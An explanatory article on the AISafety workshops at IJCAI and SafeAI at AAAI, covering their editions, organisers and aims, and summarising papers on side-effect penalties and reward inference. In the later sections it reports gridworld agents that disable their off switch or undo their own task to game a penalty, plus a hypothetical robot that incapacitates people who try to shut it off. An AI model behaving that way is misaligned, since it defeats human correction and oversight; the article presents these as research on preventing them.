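# The AISafety Workshop Series at IJCAI

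## How the workshops were organised, held and published

AISafety is a workshop on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) that ran alongside the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). It first met in August 2019, and the latest edition found is from 2024. Largely the same organisers ran a sister workshop, SafeAI, which first met in January 2019 at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). They wanted both workshops to bring safety engineers and alignment researchers into one discussion.

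Safety engineering is the discipline of finding the hazards in a system, reducing their risk and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a driverless car, a safety engineer asks how often its cameras will miss a pedestrian at dusk, what the car does when that happens, and what evidence would be enough to allow it on a public road.

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, including when the stated objective is wrong or incomplete. Suppose the designers of the same car score it on short journeys and few collisions. An alignment researcher asks what unwanted behaviour the car might learn in order to raise its score, such as cutting in so that other drivers have to brake. Better cameras would not prevent this, because the car would already see the other drivers.

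AISafety's 2019 call for papers listed topics from both fields together. These included certification and V&V (verification and validation, which check that a system meets its specification and that the specification meets the need). The list also included reward hacking, where a system reaches a high score in a way its designers did not intend, and corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off.

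### Conferences and their workshops

IJCAI and the AAAI conference both cover all of AI research. A co-located workshop is a smaller meeting on one topic, held in the same city and usually in the days just before the main programme. Under IJCAI's 2026 call for workshop proposals, a workshop can last from half a day to two days. The conference supplies the room, logistical support and some publicity, while the workshop's organisers issue their own call for papers and run the sessions. Participants pay a separate fee and do not have to register for the main conference.

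Under IJCAI's 2026 rules, organisers of continuing workshops must submit a proposal and compete for a place, just like organisers of new ones. A committee considers the topic, the quality of the proposal, past attendance and overlap with other workshops, and may ask the proposers of similar workshops to merge. IJCAI can also cancel a workshop that draws too few people to cover its costs.

### The editions

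Each edition of AISafety has a volume in CEUR-WS, a free online series for workshop proceedings.

| AISafety edition | Place and date | Main conference | CEUR-WS volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Macao, 11–12 August 2019 | IJCAI-19 | 2419 |
| 2020 | Yokohama / online, January 2021 | IJCAI-PRICAI 2020 | 2640 |
| 2021 | Online, 19–20 August 2021 | IJCAI-21 | 2916 |
| 2022 | Vienna, 24–25 July 2022 | IJCAI-ECAI 2022 | 3215 |
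| 2023 (joint with Safe RL) | Macao, 21–22 August 2023 | IJCAI-23 | 3505 |
| 2024 | Jeju, 4 August 2024 | IJCAI-24 | 3856 |

PRICAI and ECAI are the Pacific Rim and European AI conferences, with which IJCAI joined forces in those two years.

Unusually, anyone could read the 2020 edition's papers about half a year before the workshop met. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2020* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2020) gives the place as Yokohama and the date as January 2021, but the volume went online on 16 July 2020. The dblp bibliography's page *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)* lists the edition under "Online Event / Yokohama, Japan". The new January date put the workshop within a few weeks of SafeAI's 2021 edition. The next AISafety, in August 2021, was held only online, according to *The IJCAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety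 (AISafety2021)* (Espinoza, Pedroza and colleagues, 2021).

In 2023 AISafety shared its programme with Safe RL, a workshop on safe reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding the results of its actions). According to Safe RL's *AI Safety* page, the two workshops agreed on a common schedule but kept separate committees and deadlines, and each chose its own papers. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore has fourteen editors, including four who sat on neither of AISafety's committees that year.

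The proceedings give more precise dates than the calls for papers, which listed 19–21 August for 2023 and 3–5 August for 2024. *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang et al., 2024) confirms that the Jeju edition met only on 4 August.

SafeAI has five volumes in the same series, from *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) to *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2023 (SafeAI 2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

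| SafeAI edition | Place and date | CEUR-WS volume |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Honolulu, 27 January 2019 | 2301 |
| 2020 | New York, 7 February 2020 | 2560 |
| 2021 | Online, 8 February 2021 | 2808 |
| 2022 | Online, February 2022 | 3087 |
| 2023 | Washington DC, 13–14 February 2023 | 3381 |

SafeAI seems not to have been held in 2024. AAAI's published workshop programme for that February in Vancouver does not include it. The list at the head of the programme is incomplete, with 30 entries, one of them marked as cancelled. But Akinli-Kocak, Bianco and colleagues, reporting on the workshops in AAAI's online magazine, give a total of 35 and name the five missing from the list, and SafeAI is not among them. The workshop's website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still advertises the 2023 edition.

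The "SafeAI 2025" website belongs to a different conference, Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), though it is easy to mistake for a sixth edition of SafeAI. UAI's *Workshops* (2025) lists it as the "1st Workshop on Safe AI", with one organiser from Eindhoven University of Technology and one from the aircraft maker Embraer. Neither edited any SafeAI volume. The site's *Call for Papers* specifies UAI's paper format and offers no formal proceedings.

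### The organisers

Eighteen people edited the eleven volumes of the two series, and ten of them edited more than one.

| Organiser | Employer | AISafety | SafeAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huáscar Espinoza | CEA; from 2021 ECSEL, later KDT and Chips Joint Undertaking | 2019–2024 | 2019–2022 |
| Gabriel Pedroza | CEA; from 2023 Ansys | 2021–2024 | 2022–2023 |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Universitat Politècnica de València | 2019–2024 | 2019–2023 |
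| Xiaowei Huang | University of Liverpool | 2019–2024 | 2019–2023 |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | University of Hong Kong; from 2023 ETH Zurich | 2019–2024 | 2020–2023 |
| Richard Mallah | Future of Life Institute | 2019–2024 | 2020–2023 |
| John McDermid | University of York | 2020–2024 | 2020–2023 |
| Mauricio Castillo-Effen | Lockheed Martin | 2020–2024 | 2019–2023 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | University of Cambridge | 2019–2021 | 2019–2022 |
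| Andreas Theodorou | Umeå University; in 2024 Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya | 2023–2024 | 2023 |

The mix of employers fits the workshops' purpose. CEA, the French atomic energy commission, is a state research body, and Lockheed Martin builds military aircraft; both work with systems whose failure can kill people. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from powerful technology. Cambridge has a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival and sponsored the first AISafety (CSER, *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*). *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019) also had an editor from Thales, the French electronics and defence company, and one from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, but neither editor returned.

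Espinoza's name comes first on every volume up to the summer of 2021. The lists are not alphabetical, so first place probably marks the lead. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2021* (Espinoza, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) added Pedroza as the last of nine editors. By then Espinoza had left CEA for the ECSEL Joint Undertaking, a European partnership that funds electronics research. Half a year later Pedroza, still at CEA, headed the list for the first time, in *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022 (SafeAI 2022)* (Pedroza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2022), and he headed every later one. After he moved to the engineering simulation software company Ansys, the CEA researchers Nikolaos Matragkas and Fabio Arnez joined him as editors in 2023 and 2024 respectively. Each of the eleven volumes had at least one editor from CEA.

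The 2023 call for papers divided the people in charge into an organising committee, under Pedroza, and a steering committee. Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Castillo-Effen, Mallah and McDermid all moved to the steering committee. Of the 2019 organisers, only Huang and Chen remained on the organising committee.

Ó hÉigeartaigh is last listed as an organiser in the SafeAI volume of February 2022. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (Pedroza, Chen and colleagues, 2022), from that July, does not list him, and neither do the 2023 and 2024 volumes. None of the volumes gives a reason. His departure left no organiser from Cambridge, though a Cambridge researcher, John Burden, still reviewed papers for the 2024 edition. It also left Mallah's institute as the only organiser's employer whose main business is the long-range risk that alignment researchers tend to worry about.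 One departure is weak evidence of a change of direction, and the workshop programmes are a better test.

### Reviewing and publication

The reviewing rules hardly changed. In the calls for 2019, 2021, 2023 and 2024, two or three members of the programme committee were to read each paper. Reviewing was single-blind, meaning reviewers knew who the authors were but authors did not know who the reviewers were. Authors could choose to hide their names.

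From 2021 at the latest, AISafety told authors that it was "happy to receive papers that have not been accepted for IJCAI", and invited them to include the conference's reviews. SafeAI made the same offer in 2020 to authors whose papers AAAI had rejected. Workshops commonly accept such papers, and the practice is not much of a guide to their quality. Some of the papers may, however, have been written for a general AI audience and submitted to the workshop only after the conference rejected them.

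The organisers invited full technical papers, shorter position papers and proposals for technical talks, which needed only a one-page abstract. The talks suit engineers in industry, who may have experience to report but no time or permission to write a paper. Full papers were six or seven pages long in 2019 and seven to nine in 2023, when the limit included references. After the online years, the organisers became strict about attendance. In the calls for 2023 and 2024, they wrote in capitals that the workshop was in-person only, with exceptions at the committee's discretion.

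CSER's *SafeAI 2019* page, written after the first SafeAI, gives two reasons for holding such workshops regularly: they "embed safety in the wider field", and they provide a publication venue for good research on AI safety. CEUR-WS served as that venue. Authors keep the copyright and release the paper under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit. Because CEUR-WS is archival, nobody can withdraw a paper after publication.

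That may be why the 2023 and 2024 AISafety calls let authors keep accepted papers out of the proceedings. SafeAI had the same clause for its 2023 edition, but the AISafety calls for 2019 and 2021 do not mention it. Authors who hoped to publish at a larger conference had good reason to opt out, since many conferences refuse work that has already appeared in an archival series. CEUR-WS has a similar rule, and Safe RL warned its authors in 2023 that papers for the joint volume had to be original and not under submission elsewhere. Their papers went on the Safe RL website whether or not they appeared in the volume.

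The volumes may therefore omit papers that people presented, especially in 2023, and a talk without a paper appears only as a line in the programme. AISafety's first three volumes went online before their workshops opened, so they contain the papers the committee had accepted, which may differ from what was presented on the day. The 2023 volume came out about two months after the event. *Proceedings of the IJCAI 2024 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) came out four months after the workshop.

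### After 2024

AISafety does not appear in the workshop lists found for IJCAI 2025 and 2026. The 2025 conference met in Montreal and then Guangzhou, and IJCAI published three workshop lists for it. The earliest has numbers 1 to 34 without a gap. The later Montreal list adds number 35 but omits 1, 7, 12, 13, 19, 20 and 28. The Guangzhou list has those seven and number 36, so the two city lists together account for every workshop that year.

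The evidence that AISafety was absent in 2026, when the conference was held in Bremen, is nearly as strong. IJCAI's list of workshops is numbered up to 41 and lacks only number 31. AISafety is not among the 40 workshops listed, although several others on safety are. It is not known what number 31 was. It may have been merged with another workshop, as four of the entries are joint workshops. Cancellation is a less obvious explanation, because the list includes a cancelled workshop and marks it as cancelled.

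There is no known closing statement from the organisers. Workshops must reapply to continue, so the workshop's absence could mean that nobody submitted a proposal or that IJCAI declined one.

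## The organisers' case for a single field

The organisers made their case a few sentences at a time in calls for papers, prefaces and slides, and do not seem to have written it out in full. In its strongest form, the argument starts from the limits of safety engineering and concludes that people who study today's AI and people who study much more capable future systems should work together.

### The argument

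In its 2019 call for papers, AISafety described the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering as "inadequate" for AI, especially machine learning, that acts on the physical world with growing autonomy. The call does not name those assumptions, but *IAA Report on AI Safety and Assurance*, an undated Johns Hopkins University report by Wang and Englander, does. Designers used to be able to work with experts to identify almost everything that could go wrong. They could analyse the software because people could understand it, and test it in conditions close to real use. If a problem remained, they could restrict where the system operated.

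Learning systems weaken each of these steps. A driverless car in a busy city meets more situations than anyone can list, whereas an aircraft's autopilot deals with runways and open air. A learning system may also find a solution its designers never considered, and its learned model may be too complex for anyone to inspect. If it keeps learning after release, the system in use will differ somewhat from the one the engineers tested.

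Designers also hand over judgement to the machine. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024), which McDermid co-wrote, gives the example of driving from York to London, a loosely stated goal whose details a human driver would fill in but an autonomous system must settle itself. Some of these decisions involve values. SafeAI argued in 2020 that ethical standards, levels of safety and degrees of liability all vary, and that designers can analyse the trade-offs only by making ethics part of the engineering problem. The designers of a driverless car, for instance, must decide how much delay to accept for a small reduction in risk. Their answer becomes part of the car's objective even if nobody discusses it, so safety engineers must also address the alignment researcher's question of what the objective should be.

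SafeAI's organisers wanted to cover general systems as well as those built for one application, because general systems may bring unanticipated risks. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, a project led by Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, contrasts a machine translation system with a home assistant that takes on more and more daily tasks. The assistant is hard for safety engineers to assess because they normally judge a system against a stated use.

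All this gives safety engineers good reason to talk to AI researchers and ethicists, but not yet to people who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a human's. *AI Safety Landscape*, a set of slides from February 2020 by Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, supplies the missing step: a range of AGI safety issues, such as value alignment and explainability, have analogues in present-day systems. If the analogues are close, engineers can try out ideas from long-term research on existing systems, and long-term researchers get evidence. The case for a single field is much weaker if the analogues are loose.

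### The guiding questions

AISafety's 2019 call listed ten questions based on these concerns, and the 2020 call repeated them all. Four concern engineering practice: how to build trustable software architectures, what existing safety methods achieve and where the gaps are, what safe interaction between people and automated decision-making requires, and what industry has learned. Two concern how to evaluate AI systems by their risks and how to evaluate AI safety itself. Two more concern ethics: whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality", which the calls leave undefined, and how features such as explainability and accountability contribute to safety. The calls also request "paradigm shift articles". *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) prints SafeAI's list, which had eight questions and left out those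 on explainability and on evaluating AI safety.

The remaining question, which is on both lists, asks how a system's capability and generality affect its level of risk, and what trade-offs with performance follow. It is the closest to long-term alignment research, where a common worry is that a system becomes more dangerous as it becomes able to do more. One of the organisers co-wrote a partial answer, *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020), which proposed treating generality, capability and control as quantities and worked out measures of them for simple agents in a toy scenario. With such measures, the divide between narrow and general AI would become a matter of degree, and both communities could place their systems on the same scales. However, results from a toy scenario are far from enough to show that this works for real systems.

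In the 2024 preface, Pedroza and colleagues kept the original ten questions and added an eleventh, "How to safeguard GenAI/LLMs/ML?" It covers generative AI, large language models and machine learning, which is so broad that it hardly tells authors which problem to work on. The reasoning around the questions had also changed. Pedroza and colleagues used SafeAI's wording about values and trade-offs. They still called for bridging short-term and long-term perspectives, but they did not mention AGI by name or repeat the 2019 claim about the assumptions of safety engineering.

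### Ten-minute talks and discussants

In *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, the organisers (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2020) told participants that the community "must be voraciously interdisciplinary if it is to be useful". They warned that, with so many perspectives present, somebody could probably criticise any paper harshly for missing an important issue. They still asked people to be critical, but constructive.

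SafeAI's organisers explained the format most fully in their 2021 call. Each presenter had ten minutes. The organisers described a talk as at best "an advert for the paper" and warned that a longer, more detailed one might alienate people from other disciplines. After the talks, a discussant critically reviewed the session's papers, and the presenters joined a group debate with the audience. Discussants were typically programme committee members or presenters from other sessions, so at least one person from outside the session had to read the papers closely. AISafety still used the same roles in 2024.

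The SafeAI 2020 programme had some pairings of the kind the organisers wanted. Mallah, from the Future of Life Institute, was the discussant for a session on assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Alec Banks, from a British defence laboratory, was the discussant for the session that included Burden and Hernández-Orallo's paper. Sessions had 20 minutes per paper, so if speakers kept to ten, about half the time was left for criticism and debate.

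But the format applied only to full papers. The same programme lists 14 full papers and 15 posters, and each poster had a two-minute presentation and no discussant. The posters included work on the incentives of AI agents and on side effects, which are changes an agent makes to its surroundings that its task did not require and its objective did not penalise. Some of the work closest to alignment was therefore left out of the part of the day designed to bring the two communities into contact.

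### The AI Safety Landscape

The organisers also wanted a result that would last beyond a day's debate. They gave the second day of AISafety 2019 to the AI Safety Landscape, a project to agree on the field's terms, scope and gaps. They planned short talks by invited speakers on each part of the landscape, along with structured panel discussions. The University of York's *AI Safety 2019* lists McDermid among the announced speakers.

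In their slides, Espinoza and colleagues argued for the project on the grounds that AI safety had only recently been recognised as a legitimate domain and was stretching the limits of safety engineering. They thought people needed more consensus on terminology before they could agree on what theory and technical solutions existed and what was missing. The organisers wanted to concentrate on generally accepted knowledge that would apply to most AI safety problems.

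They meant to align the project with three existing maps:

- The Future of Life Institute had a landscape of AI safety research, with Mallah as its lead author, according to Long Now Boston.
- The Assuring Autonomy International Programme at York, which McDermid directed, had a Body of Knowledge. This offers developers practical guidance on assurance and regulation, such as how to analyse the hazards of a robot that works beside people.
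- The AI company DeepMind divided technical safety into specification (stating the right objective), robustness (coping with disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling a system in operation).

Two of the three maps thus had a leading figure among the organisers. Combining them would still have been hard, because York's guidance follows a developer's needs while DeepMind's scheme sorts problems by type.

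The organisers first expected to publish a series of workshop reports, which might grow into a formal body of knowledge, an agreed account of what people in a field should know. By the second meeting, at Bloomberg's offices on 6 February 2020, the day before SafeAI, they were planning an interactive online knowledge base with separate entry points for researchers, engineers, regulators and even laypeople. This might also lead to standards.

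Participants also discussed whether AGI belonged in the landscape. Its parallels with present-day systems were a reason to include it. But AGI was still hypothetical, and some of its safety issues would not appear in practice until more powerful systems existed, so covering them might be of little use to engineers and regulators in the near term. Participants also noticed that policy and governance were missing from the proposed categories.

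At the end of the meeting, individuals at over a dozen organisations offered to help. The organisers promised a specification of the landscape's form, categories and governance within a couple of months, and planned to meet again at IJCAI in Japan that summer. The conference was then postponed to January 2021, and no published specification is known.

### From the Landscape to CLAIS

By February 2021 the project had become the Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS). Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2021) ended their slides, *The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, with an invitation to join it. CLAIS aimed to create a consensus-based online knowledge base covering terminology, technologies, research gaps and the people working on each subarea, according to its directory entry, *Consortium on the Landscape of AI Safety (CLAIS)* (2021). Wang and Englander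 named CLAIS as one of the organisations trying to integrate the separate research communities.

CLAIS has no known knowledge base or report, and no dated sign of activity after 2021. The directory still marks the consortium as "Active", but nobody has updated the entry since 1 October 2021. The Future of Life Institute's *Richard Mallah* says, in the past tense, that he was its executive director "in 2021", and by April 2025 he was running a different organisation, according to SCAI's *Richard MALLAH* (2025). AISafety's 2024 preface mentions neither the Landscape nor CLAIS. The consortium is probably inactive, but the reason is unclear. The project lost a planned meeting to the pandemic, and a knowledge base for everyone from engineers to laypeople was an ambitious task for volunteers. Its inactivity is therefore poor evidence that the two communities could not agree.

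### McDermid and Jia's collaborative model

AISafety 2020 had a session named after the Landscape, and dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2020* (2020) lists one paper in it. *Safety of Artificial Intelligence* (McDermid and Jia, 2020) proposes its own way of joining the fields. Although McDermid was an organiser, the paper opens bluntly, saying that both communities run "AI Safety" events but attendance is skewed, so the events "don't really act as a meeting of minds". It attributes this partly to the lack of common terms and of a framework for working together.

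Their model, which they call an "AI sandwich", has three layers:

1. **System safety.** Engineers identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them and build the assurance case.
2. **AI and machine learning safety.** Developers choose the data, train the model and check that it meets those requirements. "Model alignment", meaning that the model meets the design intent, belongs here.
3. **Safety-critical software engineering.** Programmers follow coding standards and use tools that find errors in the code without running it.

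Requirements pass down from the top layer, and evidence for the assurance case comes back up.

McDermid and Jia tried the model on a system that uses reinforcement learning to learn how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At each step, the system recommends one of five dose levels each for intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A sudden large change in the vasopressor dose can cause dangerous blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, so they limited the change between steps to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The system's first policy exceeded this limit for 35% of patients, compared with 2.6% for the clinicians' recorded treatments.

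One cause was that the system received only the patient's current state, without the change from the previous dose. McDermid and Jia added that information and a penalty for large changes. The share of patients with a sudden change fell by more than three quarters, to 7.87%, which was still three times the clinicians' rate. The result concerns only one hazard, and fewer sudden changes do not prove that more patients would survive.

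McDermid and Jia acknowledged that some problems remained unsolved. Safety standards may allow one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, while machine learning developers often accept error rates of a few percent. Backup systems can sometimes close part of that gap. A penalty may also be harder to build into other kinds of machine learning, which might need a separate monitor instead.

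### Shared words, different problems

A shared vocabulary can make two problems look like one. Francis Rhys Ward, who had worked at the York programme, observed in the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) that "AI safety" means different things to different people. Similarly, "assurance" in DeepMind's scheme means monitoring and controlling a system in operation, but Wang and Englander define it as justified confidence that a system will perform as expected. An operator can monitor a system closely without having that confidence.

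McDermid and Jia's translations have the same weakness. They equate avoiding side effects with avoiding hazards, which works for sepsis because clinicians already knew that sudden dose changes were dangerous. Alignment researchers worry most about harms that nobody thought to penalise. Hazard analysis aims to uncover unknown hazards, but McDermid and Jia skipped that step for brevity, so their case study cannot show how well it would work. The meaning of "alignment" also changes, since in the sandwich it means meeting a design intent that engineers can write down. Ward's example is a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables anyone who tries to switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. Researchers can learn little about that robot from a limit on dose changes.

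The organisers' best reply is that they never proposed to treat the terms as identical. In their slides, they call for "terminology mappings", which can record a partial match or the lack of one, and concede that some AGI issues differ from present-day ones. McDermid and Jia also list whether the AI community's safety problems all fit into their middle layer as an open question. The sepsis study shows a gain from combining the fields. It used clinical knowledge to identify the hazard, and research on robots that misread what people want because they lack the features to represent it helped explain why the system had not learned to avoid that hazard.

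This is a good defence of working together on overlapping problems, but a less convincing one of a single field, because it depends on careful mappings to keep the differences clear, and neither the Landscape nor CLAIS is known to have published any.

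## What safety engineers and alignment researchers published there

McDermid and Jia treated side effects as hazards that engineers can list and then penalise, whereas the alignment researchers who published at AISafety studied the case where nobody has listed them.

### Penalising side effects

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues had explained why an agent might avoid side effects without knowing what people value. People have already arranged their surroundings more or less to their liking, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

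Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a formula. They worked at DeepMind and brought the paper to the first AISafety in 2019. At each step, the agent receives

total reward = task reward − β × d

where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. The designer chooses the weight β. A penalty is more flexible than a ban: an agent that must never do anything irreversible cannot make an omelette, because it cannot break the eggs.

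Their measure of d, called relative reachability, compares what the agent can still bring about now with what it could have brought about from the baseline:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

N is the number of possible states of the world, and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach state s and 0 if it cannot. Only losses count, because the formula replaces any gain with zero.

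Suppose a world has ten states. The agent can reach all ten if it waits, but only six after it pushes a box into a corner. The reachability of four states falls from 1 to 0, so d is 4/10, or 0.4. With β set to 10, the penalty for the push is 4 points. The agent would still push the box if that were the only way to earn a reward of 50, but not if the push only saved a step or two worth a point each.

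Krakovna and colleagues tested the penalty in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares, and found that the agent's behavior depended heavily on the baseline. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be an irreversible change. Using the outcome of doing nothing as the baseline solved this problem, since the customer eats the sushi in that case too.

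But it caused another problem in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. Under many versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. To fix this, Krakovna and colleagues borrowed an idea from Turner's work and compared each action only with doing nothing at that step.

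The third gridworld had a box in the agent's way. A simpler penalty, which depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, reached its maximum whichever way the agent pushed the box, so the agent took the shorter route and trapped the box in a corner. Relative reachability penalized trapping the box more heavily, and the agent took the longer route. With the step-by-step baseline, relative reachability came close to the best possible score in all three gridworlds.

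These results are a proof of concept. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β in each gridworld and kept the one that scored best on a measure of what the designer really wanted, which was hidden from the agent. Real designers could not tune β this way unless they already had such a measure. The exact formula also requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld.

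### Conservative agency

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, looked at goals instead of states. Their agent has a set of extra goals, and for each one it estimates how much reward it could still collect after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty adds up the differences:

penalty = Σ |Q(action) − Q(nothing)|

Q is the most reward the agent can expect for one of the extra goals. Turner and colleagues divided the penalty by the total reward the agent could expect for these goals after doing nothing, multiplied the result by a weight λ, and subtracted that from the task reward.

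The extra goals can be random. Turner and colleagues argued that an agent able to achieve one goal tends to be able to achieve others. A broken machine, for example, hinders every goal that depends on something it could have made. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue random goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one, even if nobody has specified it. Turner and colleagues used 30 random goals by default but found that five were enough.

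Unlike relative reachability, this penalty also counts gains in ability, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal. It counts them because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent about to be shut down will soon be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases its abilities.

Turner and colleagues compared their agent with relative reachability and with an ordinary learning agent in five gridworlds.

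| What the agent should avoid | Turner and colleagues' penalty | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Bumping into a person | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disabling its off switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Saving a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

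The comparison used an earlier form of relative reachability, whose baseline was a world where the agent had never acted. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their step-by-step baseline and counted gains as well as losses. Krakovna and colleagues' off-switch test supports counting both. With the never-acted baseline, the agent disabled the switch under the versions of their penalty that counted only losses, but not under those that counted every change.

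The tests therefore support these two design choices more than they support the move from states to goals. The main advantage of goals is practical, as an agent can learn about 30 of them much more easily than about every pair of states. The successful agent also had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without the model disabled the off switch, because it compared the effects of acting and waiting only one step ahead.

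### What the gridworlds left out

In the SafeAI paper *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) called impact penalties promising but described several problems they thought researchers had yet to solve.

One problem with using inaction as the baseline is that doing nothing can be dangerous. If the agent is driving a car on a motorway, the baseline is probably a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had themselves noticed a version of this problem, in which an agent driving on a winding road would not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

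The step-by-step baseline also has a drawback. Suppose an agent leaves the house to go shopping, and wind through the open door could knock over a vase. Anyone would want the agent to close the door. But it receives the full penalty when it opens the door and gets nothing back for closing it. The baseline that keeps the agent from returning the first vase to the belt therefore also removes a reason to protect this one.

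Choosing the weight, λ, is also difficult. Turner and colleagues suggested that designers could lower λ gradually until the agent does something useful, which would reduce the risk of releasing an agent that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues replied that the range of good values may be very narrow, so a single step down could take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm. In a chaotic environment, where every action has large effects, there may be no good value.

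Their example of a chemical plant raises a more basic problem. An AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing the penalty's weight does not help, because the penalty contains no information about which waste is poisonous. Designers could supply that information, for instance by choosing suitable extra goals for Turner and colleagues' penalty, but they would again have to specify what people value and could again get it wrong. A crude penalty might prevent some irreversible damage, but designers would still have to think about which effects matter.

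Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports that the method scales to more complex environments. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent.

### Learning from choices people never had

Designers can also let a system infer what people want from their behavior. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, from the 2020 AISafety workshop, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) examined one way this can fail.

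Their example is a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye. The shopper never noticed that the shop also sells a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

In the method that Freedman and colleagues studied, the robot assumes that people usually pick the better options. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × reward), where β now stands for how reliably the person chooses well. To calculate the probability, the robot divides this value by the sum of the values for all the options it thinks the person had. If it is wrong about those options, it can draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible choice.

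Freedman and colleagues sorted the possible errors into five classes, according to how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's real options and whether the best option was available to the person. They tested each class 24 times in gridworlds containing lava, where a simulated person demonstrated a route. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options.

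When the person could have chosen the best route, average regret was between −0.04 and 0.04. When the person couldn't choose it but the robot believed they could, regret averaged 0.228 if the robot's list included all the person's real options, and 2.059 if it left some out. The second figure is slightly more than the reward of 2 for reaching the goal.

The worst results came when the person's choice was the worst option on the robot's list. In one case, the person had two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained shorter routes with less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long walks through lava, when the person actually disliked them.

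A few extreme cases account for much of the 2.059 average, and the median regret was zero in every class. Freedman and colleagues also drew most of the lists at random, which they acknowledged was unrealistic. But regret was still 0.666 in one test with a plausible human bias, where the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. They suggested that designers err on the side of a long list of options, since the most harmful class of error involved leaving out real ones.

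### Assurance and acceptable risk

The safety engineers at AISafety were more concerned with how to justify releasing a system. At the 2019 workshop, McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed an assurance framework for autonomous systems in which machine learning helps supply evidence for the assurance case. Engineers could update the case as the system's behaviour changed after release.

McDermid and Habli continued this work at York with a larger group. *The Safety of Autonomy* says that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement those processes, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, version dated July 2026) covers whole systems.

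An assurance case also needs a standard for how much risk is acceptable. At AISafety 2021, a German group proposed dividing the case into two claims. The first is that the system meets a numerical safety target, which engineers might derive from how safely people do the same job. The second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the developers have taken every further safety measure whose benefit justifies its cost.

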